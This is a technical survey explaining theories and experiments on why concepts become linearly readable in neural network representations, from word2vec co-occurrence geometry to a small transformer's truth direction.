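Suppose νx = 1 and νy = 0.04. In the inputs, the direction from red circle to red square is at right angles to the direction from blue circle to blue square, so the inputs score 0. The targets score 0.92. The square root of 1 × 0.04 is 0.2, so the hidden layer ends at 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Because of the square root, even a small interaction in the targets matters. Lowering νy to 0.01 raises the hidden layer's final score only to 0.82. That score reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets contain no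 interaction, as when the targets label shape and colour separately.

The score does not simply rise to this value. The table uses Yang and colleagues' exact solution for the same case, with both modes starting at 0.0001. Time is measured in multiples of how long the signal takes to reach 1.

| Time | Signal strength | Interaction strength | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.00011 | 0.80 |
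| 1 | 1 | 0.00016 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 445 | 100 | 17.9 | 0.70 |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 0.67 |

The signal at first grows 25 times as fast as the interaction, so the differences become almost perfectly parallel. Growth slows once a mode is strong, and the interaction then catches up. With smaller starting weights, the parallelism score peaks closer to 1 and the peak lasts longer. With very large starting weights, the score never rises much above its final value. A researcher who examined such a network during the peak could easily mistake this temporary structure for the final one.

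Yang and colleagues checked the pattern in small non-linear convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes. As predicted, networks with larger starting weights reached lower peak scores.

This theory also leaves out how the model computes a concept. Without a non-linear step, training can make a concept's direction more consistent between contexts, but it cannot make a concept linearly decodable if it wasn't already.

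### Depth and non-linear functions

With more hidden layers, the targets have more influence on the final score. For L hidden layers, the ratio at the last of them becomes

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1))

In the worked case, the score rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.79 with two and 0.89 with eight, and it cannot exceed the targets' score of 0.92. Within a network, the score also moves steadily from the inputs' value towards the last layer's. Halfway through the eight-layer network, α would be 0.61. Results from the convolutional networks again fit this pattern, as final scores were higher in deeper networks and scores within a network were higher in later layers.

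Non-linear functions tend to lower the score. For very wide networks, Yang and colleagues proved that the vectors after a ReLU, or after a smooth S-shaped function called erf, are never more parallel than the vectors before it. One hidden unit is enough to see why. If a unit receives s + c, its input contains no interaction, but

ReLU(s + c) = (1 + s + c + sc) / 2

The ReLU creates the interaction term sc. A later linear layer needs this term to read exclusive-or, but the term also makes shape point in different directions for red and blue objects. So when a network has to compute combinations of concepts, its directions for each original concept become less parallel across contexts.

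ReLU also changes the result of training. In the linear network, targets without interaction always lead to a score of 1. With ReLU, and under some further symmetry assumptions, they do so only if the inputs' own score is at least 0. If the interaction dominates the inputs completely, the score approaches −1, where the direction from circle to square among red objects is the direction from square to circle among blue ones. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this greater dependence on the inputs may help ReLU-like networks in next-token prediction, where nobody can design clean targets.

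A low score matters in practice when someone trains a probe in one context and uses it in another. Suppose a probe for shape uses the average difference between red squares and red circles, and we apply it to blue objects after moving the threshold to the midpoint of the two blue classes. If the blue objects' scores have a roughly normal distribution, the share of errors is about

Φ(−α·D / 2σ)

where D is the distance between the blue classes' averages, σ is the spread of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D/2σ is 2, the probe makes 2% errors when α = 1, 9% when α = 0.67 and 50% when α = 0. It may have been perfect on red objects in all three cases. Without the adjusted threshold, the errors could be more frequent still.

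If non-linear functions make directions less parallel, removing one should make probes transfer better. Yang and colleagues tested this in two large transformers, DINOv3 for images and Gemma 4 E2B for language. They replaced the activation function in a single MLP with the identity function, reran the model, and measured the residual stream just after that MLP. In DINOv3, the parallelism score for shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma, they tested 18 language pairs, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre", and measured only at the end of the network. The score rose for all 18 language pairs. Probe accuracy in new contexts rose or stayed the same for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

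The direction of the effect is consistent, but the gain is small. The result also depends on which concepts are tested. Identifying the language of a single word probably needs little computation by the last MLP, so removing that MLP's non-linear function loses little. The same change could completely remove a concept that the MLP has to compute.

### Which concepts training favours

A theory of how linear structure arises should also predict which concepts become linearly readable, and the growth equation above gives a possible answer. A mode grows in proportion to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets, so a network should learn features fastest when they are both prominent in the data and relevant to the task.

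*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) derives a similar rule for next-token prediction. It assumes a fixed list of feature combinations, called interactions, and a layer with too few dimensions to keep them all. Training with cross-entropy then preserves the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the interactions are perpendicular to each other, each one's priority is its frequency times its usefulness. For example, with invented numbers, an interaction present in 10% of contexts with a usefulness of 2 would take priority over one present in 1% with a usefulness of 10.

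When interactions overlap, they no longer have separate priorities. Once they are rescaled to have equal variance and no correlations, the theory instead identifies a whole subspace that the model preserves. This subspace does not depend on the basis used to describe it. A concept with a familiar name might lie only partly inside it, which could explain why some probes succeed only moderately.

The directions the theory picked out were the most linearly readable in artificial data, in transformers trained for the purpose and in existing language models. In the controlled experiments, they also worked best for steering. This goes further than the architectural argument, which could not explain why emotions were harder to read than animals. But the theory takes the list of interactions as given. It predicts which results a network will keep but doesn't explain how the network computes them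 from the text.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for such pressure in real language models during training. They used saved copies of two Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters) from 19 points between steps 1 and 143,000. At each point and layer, they trained linear probes for 12 concepts, including word frequency, part of speech and the type of thing a name refers to. They then calculated the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation vector, which shows how a small change to the vector would affect the loss, and measured how much of this gradient lay in the directions the probe used.

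For part of speech in the smaller model, the probe uses 15 directions out of 1,024. On average, 15 random directions would contain about 1.5% of the squared gradient (15/1,024). If the probe's directions contained 6%, four times as much, the score would be log₂ 4 = 2. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a control probe trained on random labels for each word, and call the difference Concept Energy. A positive Concept Energy means the loss is more sensitive to the concept's directions than to the control's.

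In the larger model, only 59% of the measurements were above zero over the first 32 steps, compared with 90% from step 64 onwards. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. This is what we would expect if pressure from the loss made the concepts readable. However, the order depends on how one dates the pressure. The highest peak came before the steepest rise for 8 concepts in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one, and the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated came before it for only 4 in each. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had several peaks, some of them long after decodability had levelled off, so a single date may be the wrong way to describe the pressure.

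In the smaller model, the readability of the coming verb's number (singular or plural) rose fastest around step 300, and Concept Energy peaked at about the same time, but the model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones grew fastest around step 1,400. The two models' predictions most closely resembled plain word frequencies at steps 256 and 128 and then moved away from them, but the frequencies stayed readable. A concept can therefore be linearly readable well before the matching behaviour appears, and remain so after the behaviour has changed.

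Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy measures the geometry of the loss and does not show that a model uses a concept. It also cannot explain why the concept is linear, because the directions came from a linear probe. The 12 concepts would not have included one stored in some other form.

### The last layer and the middle layers

Most of these theorems concern the end of the network, but probing and steering often work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Jiang and colleagues' theory and Park and colleagues' theory both stop at the last layer because they define the model by its final softmax. The non-linear forms that Lee and colleagues collected, such as the spiral for numbers, appeared most often in the last layer, where we would least expect them from theory.

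Yang and colleagues' theory covers earlier layers, but it doesn't explain why a score would peak in the middle ones. In their deep linear network, the score moves steadily from its value at the inputs towards its value at the last layer, so it is highest at one end or the other. This fits DINOv3, in which the score for shape rises from layer to layer. A peak in the middle would have to come from something the linear theory leaves out, perhaps non-linear functions, attention or the residual stream.

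Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different quantities. The theorems concern the angle between difference vectors, while most experiments report probe accuracy. Later layers could add other information along the probe's direction, which would lower its accuracy even if the concept's vector stayed unchanged in the residual stream. Measuring both the parallelism score and probe accuracy for the same concepts at every layer of a language model would show how much of the mismatch remains.

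Another possible reason is that middle-layer vectors affect more predictions. In an ordinary transformer, the final vector at a given position affects only the prediction of the next token. A middle-layer vector also affects predictions of later tokens, because attention heads at later positions read from it. The sentiment of a film review may hardly matter for the next word, which might be "the", but it matters for many words further on. Training should therefore favor keeping sentiment readable more strongly in the middle of the network than at the end. Since attention heads copy information through a linear map, the architectural argument from the previous section would then apply to the middle layers as well.

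This explanation is still a conjecture. Neither Jiang and colleagues' theory nor Yang and colleagues' includes attention between positions. Concept Energy would not detect the effect either, because Wang and colleagues calculated the gradient at each position only from the loss for the next token. Including the losses for later tokens would test the conjecture directly. If it is right, the loss should become more sensitive to sentiment in the middle layers, while the result for the final layer should stay exactly the same.

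## How far do word statistics determine the geometry?

Jiang and colleagues' theory starts from tokens that already have a list of concepts, and Yang and colleagues' starts from inputs that already have a certain structure. Neither explains where the structure comes from. One possible source is how often words appear near each other in text. Some older models learn a vector for each word from these statistics alone, so for those models we can calculate what the statistics contribute.

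### Vectors from a table of counts

The best-known of these models is word2vec, published by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. It gives each word a vector and trains on a large text by raising the dot product of words that appear close together and lowering it for pairs drawn at random. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear in the same short stretch of text. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec's ideal dot product for two words is essentially log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), their pointwise mutual information. But vectors with a few hundred entries can't reach the ideal for every pair in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and this result doesn't determine which approximation training will find.

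Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced its loss with a polynomial that agrees with it when the vectors are short, and chose the settings so that every pair of words counts equally. Training then minimises the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)² over all pairs, where

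Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

This number is zero for words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. For words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts, it is 0.67, close to the logarithm of 2, which is 0.69. The two measures differ more in extreme cases. For a pair that never appears together, this number is −2, while the logarithm is minus infinity.

The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, so that Mφ = λφ. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on have length 1 and their eigenvalues run from largest to smallest, the learned vector for word i is

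wᵢ = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

or a rotated version of it. Each coordinate is thus a pattern across the whole vocabulary, and a model with d dimensions keeps the d strongest patterns. Gradient descent learns them one at a time, starting with the strongest. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the approximation closely matched word2vec both during training and on standard tests, and each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic.

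A trained word2vec model only looks up a word's row in a table, so nearly everything worth explaining about its geometry is how training produced it.

### Parallelograms from attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, asked what the table must look like for king − queen to equal man − woman. They assumed that words have yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and male, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, an attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s if they agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. With each attribute a coded as +1 or −1,

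log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) = constant + γ₁a₁(i)a₁(j) + γ₂a₂(i)a₂(j) + …, where γ = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]

If every combination of attributes exists as a word, each attribute is an eigenvector, and the word's coordinate for it is √γ or −√γ. Suppose that s is 0.5 for royal and 0.2 for male. The coordinates are then 0.74 and 0.45 in size:

| Word | Royal | Male |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| queen | 0.74 | −0.45 |
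| man | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| woman | −0.74 | −0.45 |

Both differences are (0, 0.90), and the four words form a parallelogram. (The constant gives every word the same extra coordinate, which cancels in the differences.)

If the model keeps every pattern, perfect analogies require the logarithm. Factorising the ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ itself adds an eigenvector for the product of the two attributes, which is the interaction term from Yang and colleagues' theory. The differences become (0, 0.89, 0.63) and (0, 0.89, −0.63), and the parallelism score drops from 1 to 0.33. A model with too few dimensions to include the interaction would still have perfect analogies. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors made from the logarithm solved more of a standard set of 19,544 analogies than vectors made from the ratio, and that their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

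*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) had already worked out which co-occurrence statistics a set of word pairs needs for exact analogies. Independent attributes would explain why language has such statistics. Real attributes are only roughly independent, and most combinations of them have no word. But in a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well after the researchers added noise and discarded 85% of the possible words. Words with several meanings, like "bank", don't fit the model. Relations that don't behave like independent attributes may also be one reason GloVe did so much worse on the larger analogy test mentioned earlier.

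### Why months form a circle

Some attributes, such as the time of year, have more than two values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted how often the names of months appear near each other on Wikipedia and found that this depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. For example, January and February co-occur about as much as November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the table of counts unchanged. They proved that the eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves.

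We can check this by hand with four seasons. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

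Multiplying it by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for spring, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for summer, −0.8 for autumn and 0 for winter. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The others work the same way:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
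| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

To get coordinates, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the two middle patterns, the nonzero coordinates have size √0.8/√2, or about 0.63. Spring is at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), so the seasons lie in order on a circle of radius 0.63. For n evenly spaced words, the radius is √(2λ/n), where λ is the eigenvalue shared by the two patterns. The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. The last pattern raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle.

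Twelve months have more patterns, with one, two, three or more cycles per year. Co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the distance between months, so the patterns with the fewest cycles have the largest eigenvalues, and the circle dominates.

Historical years also have a symmetric table, but they don't wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. The vectors lie on an open curve with ripples. In the Wikipedia vectors, this curve has kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many articles about the wars, which make those years unlike their neighbours and weaken the symmetry.

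The theory also explains why linear probes can read dates and places from vectors that lie on curves. A sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and a linear probe can compute such a sum. If the probe uses the r strongest patterns, its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for a date and 1/√r for a position on a map. The researchers tested this on the vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 of them and testing on 60 others. When the probe used as many patterns as it had training examples, it fitted the training years perfectly, as described earlier, but its error on the test years was highest. A probe that reads dates well may therefore be combining several waves rather than finding a single "year" feature in the model.

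### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often months appear with each other, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the co-occurrence table, although they describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that appear together only by chance, and left the months' co-occurrences with other words unchanged. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the original values of the deleted entries.

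Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is largest at zero. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

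for some function K. The symmetry is then no longer an assumption about months. It follows from an unobserved quantity, the season, that affects many words at once. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion affects only 144 entries out of 625 million.

The four seasons show how co-occurrences with other words can restore the circular order after the entries between seasons are deleted. If each season has one companion word (say "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski") with the same co-occurrences as the season itself, the seasons still lie on a circle of radius 0.63. Setting all 16 entries between seasons to zero lowers the eigenvalue of the strongest circular patterns from 1.6 to 1.29 and reduces the radius to 0.42. With ten companions per season, the radius after deletion is 0.58.

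Karkada and colleagues confirmed that the words appearing alongside the months matter. After deleting the month-to-month co-occurrence entries, they could recover the order of the months from ten strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen". Chiang and colleagues had found a similar result for analogies in 2020, when king − queen + woman still led to "man" after they removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen".

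These results complicate the earlier proposal to test a direction's origin by altering the training text and checking whether the direction changes. Word statistics may still be responsible for a direction that survives a narrow deletion, because the same information is spread over thousands of other words. A convincing test would have to alter the seasonal words as well.

### Chords and stars

One kind of symmetry produces a circle, and other symmetries should produce other shapes. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to any set of words with a group of symmetries, meaning relabellings that leave every co-occurrence unchanged. They proved that the group determines which patterns can appear as coordinates, while the text determines how strong each one is. The possible patterns are the entries of the group's irreducible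 representations, the smallest sets of matrices that can be combined to give every way the group can act on vectors. For the months, these patterns are the familiar waves. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the co-occurrence account to concepts that form hierarchies.

Storan and colleagues tested their theory on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Music theory allows the chords to be relabelled by transposition, which shifts every chord by the same interval, and by inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. If neither changes the statistics, the major and minor chords should lie on interleaved circles. A table of these statistics with exact symmetry has 19 independent numbers, compared with 300 in the unrestricted table, but it accounted for 82% of the variation in the real one. The average cosine between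 the predicted positions and the computed vectors was 0.98. The strongest plane arranges the chords in the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to describe how keys are related.

They also examined how language models represent 188 stars and constellations. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, the waves of a sphere. The three slowest waves give an object's position on the sphere, and faster ones add finer variation. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the slowest waves matched the objects' true positions with an average cosine of 0.92, and the faster ones were also present. Vectors computed from four old stargazing guides reached 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. They estimate that matching the model would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind.

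This evidence is weaker than the evidence from chords. Storan and colleagues chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrences tracked the true angles. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such correlation. Since nobody can count co-occurrences in Mistral's training data, Storan's team replaced the co-occurrence table with dot products between the model's activation vectors. This tests whether the activations have the symmetry, but not whether the symmetry came from the text. The researchers say that applying their theorems to language models "rests on an empirical premise".

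### How often a model has to see a fact

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied three models with public training data: OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion. They began with 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, and dropped one because "Antarctica" was the answer 74% of the time. For the two OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens of training text to count how often each subject had appeared with its object by each of eight points in training.

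Their measure of linearity differs from a probe's accuracy. When the model completes "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and o the final vector, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear layers lie between the two. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single matrix and offset could stand in for all of them, for every musician:

o ≈ Ws + b

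They estimated W from the average derivative of o with respect to s over eight examples. They used W to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and they call the success rate of such changes causality.

Across relations, causality correlated more strongly with how often subject and object had appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo. It didn't matter when in training a relation passed this threshold. Some relations had passed it by the first measurement, after 41 billion tokens, and were already linear.

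A model can also recall facts without a single linear map for them. Given a few examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for this relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. How the model retrieves these facts is unknown.

Frequency and linearity are linked strongly enough that linearity helps estimate frequency. A statistical model fitted to OLMo used linearity measures and output probabilities to estimate how often an answer occurred in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of answers, compared with 42% when it used only output probabilities and accuracy.

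All of this evidence is correlational. Frequent relations, such as countries and their capitals, may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how regular they are or how many possible answers they have. Training a model on text with altered frequencies would separate these explanations, but Merullo and colleagues did not do this. The finding does fit the rule in *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* that training prioritizes what is common and useful. But we can use frequency only to predict when to expect the matrix W, not to identify which heads and MLPs perform the computation that W approximates.

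### From word vectors to transformers

The evidence that the theory applies to deep networks is mostly resemblance. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776". The activation vectors for months formed a circle, and those for years formed a rippled curve, much like the word vectors. For US states, the strongest patterns were slow waves across the map, as predicted, after the researchers excluded one that mainly distinguished states with two-token names.

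Such a match is good evidence that the statistics predict the final shape. It supports the suggestion that correlations in the training data are why the weekdays are arranged in a circle. But a transformer has to construct its vectors from the words in its context. A word-embedding model has a single vector for "May" as both the month and the verb, so the vector lies off the circle of months. When Gemma received the word alone, the vector for "May" stayed off the circle at every layer. After "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over the layers, so some combination of heads and MLPs must have used the earlier words to move the vector. The co-occurrence theory predicts where "May" should end up, but it doesn't identify which heads and MLPs move it there.

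Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how far averages can replace this computation. For the 1,000 most common tokens, they recorded each head's attention from one token to another, averaged over a large sample of text. Starting from the embeddings, they used these fixed averages and the model's own weights to predict each token's average vector layer by layer. They also tried replacing the averages with something simpler. The table gives the cosine between the predicted and real average vectors, after subtracting what all tokens have in common.

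| Source of the attention pattern | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention, measured at each layer | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence within five words | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| None (each token on its own) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| First layer's average attention, reused throughout | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Co-occurrence does only slightly better than ignoring the context, and worse than the measured attention. The co-occurrence version also still uses all of the model's trained embeddings, value matrices and MLPs, so it is far from a prediction based on statistics alone. The low scores in the last row show that attention changes in important ways from layer to layer, which a single table of word pairs cannot capture.

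Averages work much better early in training. Adler and colleagues took saved copies of three Pythia models and, for the same common tokens, replaced each head's output with a prediction from its average behaviour that took into account which words were present but not their order. For about the first 100 steps, the replacement left the loss almost unchanged, although by the end of that period the models gave the right next token more than 20 times the probability they had at the start. After step 128, the replacement began to raise the loss, and its effect grew rapidly through the period when induction heads form. At the end of training, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, but with the replacement all three had similar losses. The larger models' advantage therefore came from the part of the computation that depends on the particular context.

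To represent the months, a transformer can start from token embeddings that may already be arranged much like word2vec's vectors. It can't do the same for truth, because no single word in "Paris is the capital of France" is true or false. Even if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model has to combine the words in a statement before it can classify the statement as true or false.

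## How does a small transformer compute a linear truth direction?

In October 2025, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues presented a transformer small enough that we can see from its weights how it combines a statement's words to tell whether the statement is true. Their paper, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, also derives how training could produce those weights.

### Why it pays to notice a falsehood

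Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With capitals as the attributes, a text might be "France Paris Italy Rome". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from the full list. "True" therefore means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject. The text contains no other word to indicate whether its attributes were drawn at random.

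A model that has memorised the capitals can use the first pair to distinguish true texts from random ones, which helps it predict the last token. Suppose ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes. If the model ignores the first pair, its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of about 99% and divide the remaining 1% evenly among the others. In a random text, the attribute that appears then usually has a probability of about 1 in 51,200, which gives a loss of 15.6 bits. If the model instead spreads its prediction evenly whenever the first pair is wrong, that loss falls to 9 bits. It can also give the correct attribute all the probability in true texts, which reduces the loss on each by 0.014 bits. Averaged over all texts, using the first pair reduces the loss by about 0.08 bits.

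When there are many attributes, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is largest, at one bit, when half the texts are true. It is zero when all of them are.

The saving exists only because the two attributes in a text are right or wrong together. Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that real text also behaves this way. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) had earlier proposed that language models group writers with common features into personas and use these to distinguish true statements from false ones. A model might recognise a persona by its style, such as the formal tone of an encyclopedia, but the four-token texts have no style.

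The evidence that real text behaves this way comes from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of documents labelled for whether each event happened. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 2,913 of the documents and kept only the events whose labels were certain, 2.1% of which had not happened. If the events that had not happened were scattered independently, 0.044% of the pairs of events within a document would consist of two of them. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

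This is weak support for the hypothesis, because Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge only from the text, not from outside knowledge. In "The army did not attack", the attack is an event that certainly did not happen, but the sentence may well be true. The statistics therefore show that denials cluster, not that false claims do. The clustering is also much weaker than in the artificial texts. If one event in a document did not happen, the chance that another did not happen rises from about 2% to about 4%. In the artificial texts, one wrong attribute guarantees that the generator drew the other at random too.

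### How the terms cancel

The model has a single attention head and no MLP. In its simplest version, the head averages over all the tokens so far, giving each equal weight. Each token has an input vector (its embedding) and an output vector (its vector in the unembedding). All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Training changes only the value matrix W, which the head applies to each token's vector before averaging.

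After training, W does roughly this:

W·in(France) = out(Paris) − in(France)

W·in(Paris) = in(France) − out(Paris)

Each token adds the vector of its partner and subtracts its own, with subjects always in input form and attributes in output form. In the trained network the four terms have different positive coefficients, but setting them all to 1 makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The head adds up what the subject and the attribute contribute:

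| First pair | Sum | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Italy, Rome | 0 | 0 |
| France, Rome | out(Paris) − in(France) + in(Italy) − out(Rome) | 4 |
| Italy, Paris | out(Rome) − in(Italy) + in(France) − out(Paris) | 4 |

If the pair is correct, everything cancels. If it is wrong, four perpendicular vectors of length 1 remain, so the squared length is 4.

A linear probe still can't read truth from these sums. The two false sums point in opposite directions and the true sums lie at zero between them, so no flat boundary separates false from true. Changing the coefficients doesn't help, because each sum still adds a part from the subject to a part from the attribute, and the earlier proof that no linear probe can read exclusive-or from its two bits still applies.

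Normalisation, a non-linear step that divides the whole vector by its length, solves the problem. Suppose every vector also has a component of size 1 in a direction that all the texts share, such as the one that marks the token's position. In a true text, this is the only component left, so the vector has length 1 and the shared component stays at 1. In a false text, the length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so the shared component shrinks to about 0.45. A probe that reads only this component, with a threshold of 0.7, then separates true texts from false ones.

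These numbers are a simplification. In the toy model, averaging over two tokens halves the sum, and the current token's own embedding adds another component of size 1. With all coefficients still at 1, the shared component at the first attribute is 0.71 for true texts and 0.58 for false ones. The gap is smaller, but a plane can still separate the two groups.

The probe's direction in this example is the position marker, which is identical in every text before normalisation and so carries no information about truth at that stage. The toy model's unembedding does not read from this direction either. If a researcher deleted it after normalisation, the model's predictions would be unchanged, and the researcher could easily conclude that the model makes no use of truth.

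Truth affects the model's predictions through the length of the vector. The vector is longer after a false pair, so dividing by its length shrinks all the scores for the next token and makes the model less confident. The terms that don't cancel also affect the scores. After "France Rome Japan", the leftover out(Paris) gives Paris the same score as Tokyo. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the correct attribute of the second subject scores higher than all others after a true pair, but only ties for the highest score after a false one.

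### How training builds the circuit

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that three large steps of gradient descent, starting from a value matrix of zeros, produce this structure in a version of the model without position vectors. The match is exact apart from small errors that shrink as the number of subjects grows.

The first step trains the model to predict "Paris" after "France", so W comes to add out(Paris) when it receives in(France). The second step trains the same prediction. Because of the normalisation, the score for Paris now depends on out(Paris)'s share of the vector's length. Adding more of out(Paris) or removing in(France) raises that score, and the gradient does both.

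In the third step, the model learns to predict the second attribute. After it has read "France Paris Italy", the average still contains out(Paris) − in(France) from the first pair, which takes up length that out(Rome) could use. The gradient cancels this difference by making "Paris" contribute the opposite, in(France) − out(Paris).

None of these steps requires a false text. In the proof, the random texts contribute only negligible terms, and the same structure forms when ρ is 1. The model learns to clear a pair once it has finished with it, and it can detect falsehoods only because a mismatched pair doesn't clear. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a model with fixed attention, trained only on true texts, separated true from false.

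The results were different when they trained all the weights, including the embeddings and the attention pattern. Their main example had one layer, 512 subjects, 256 dimensions and ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model had memorised the pairs, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even when the first pair was wrong. Truth became linearly readable at the second subject only after around 7,500 batches, or about a million texts, of which some 10,000 were random. This change was abrupt, and at roughly the same time the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false pair.

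Probes on the embeddings and on the attention layer's output before normalisation did no better than always guessing the more common class, but probes on the output after normalisation succeeded. This is good evidence that the fully trained model relies on the same non-linear step as the simplified one.

But when ρ was 1, truth never became readable in the fully trained model, contrary to the toy theory. The attention head had learned to attend only to the current token. This removes the leftover from the first pair more simply, because the pair never enters the average. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated that the gradient on true texts pushes attention this way. At ρ = 0.999 truth still became readable, though later than at lower values, and they concede that their calculation doesn't explain why.

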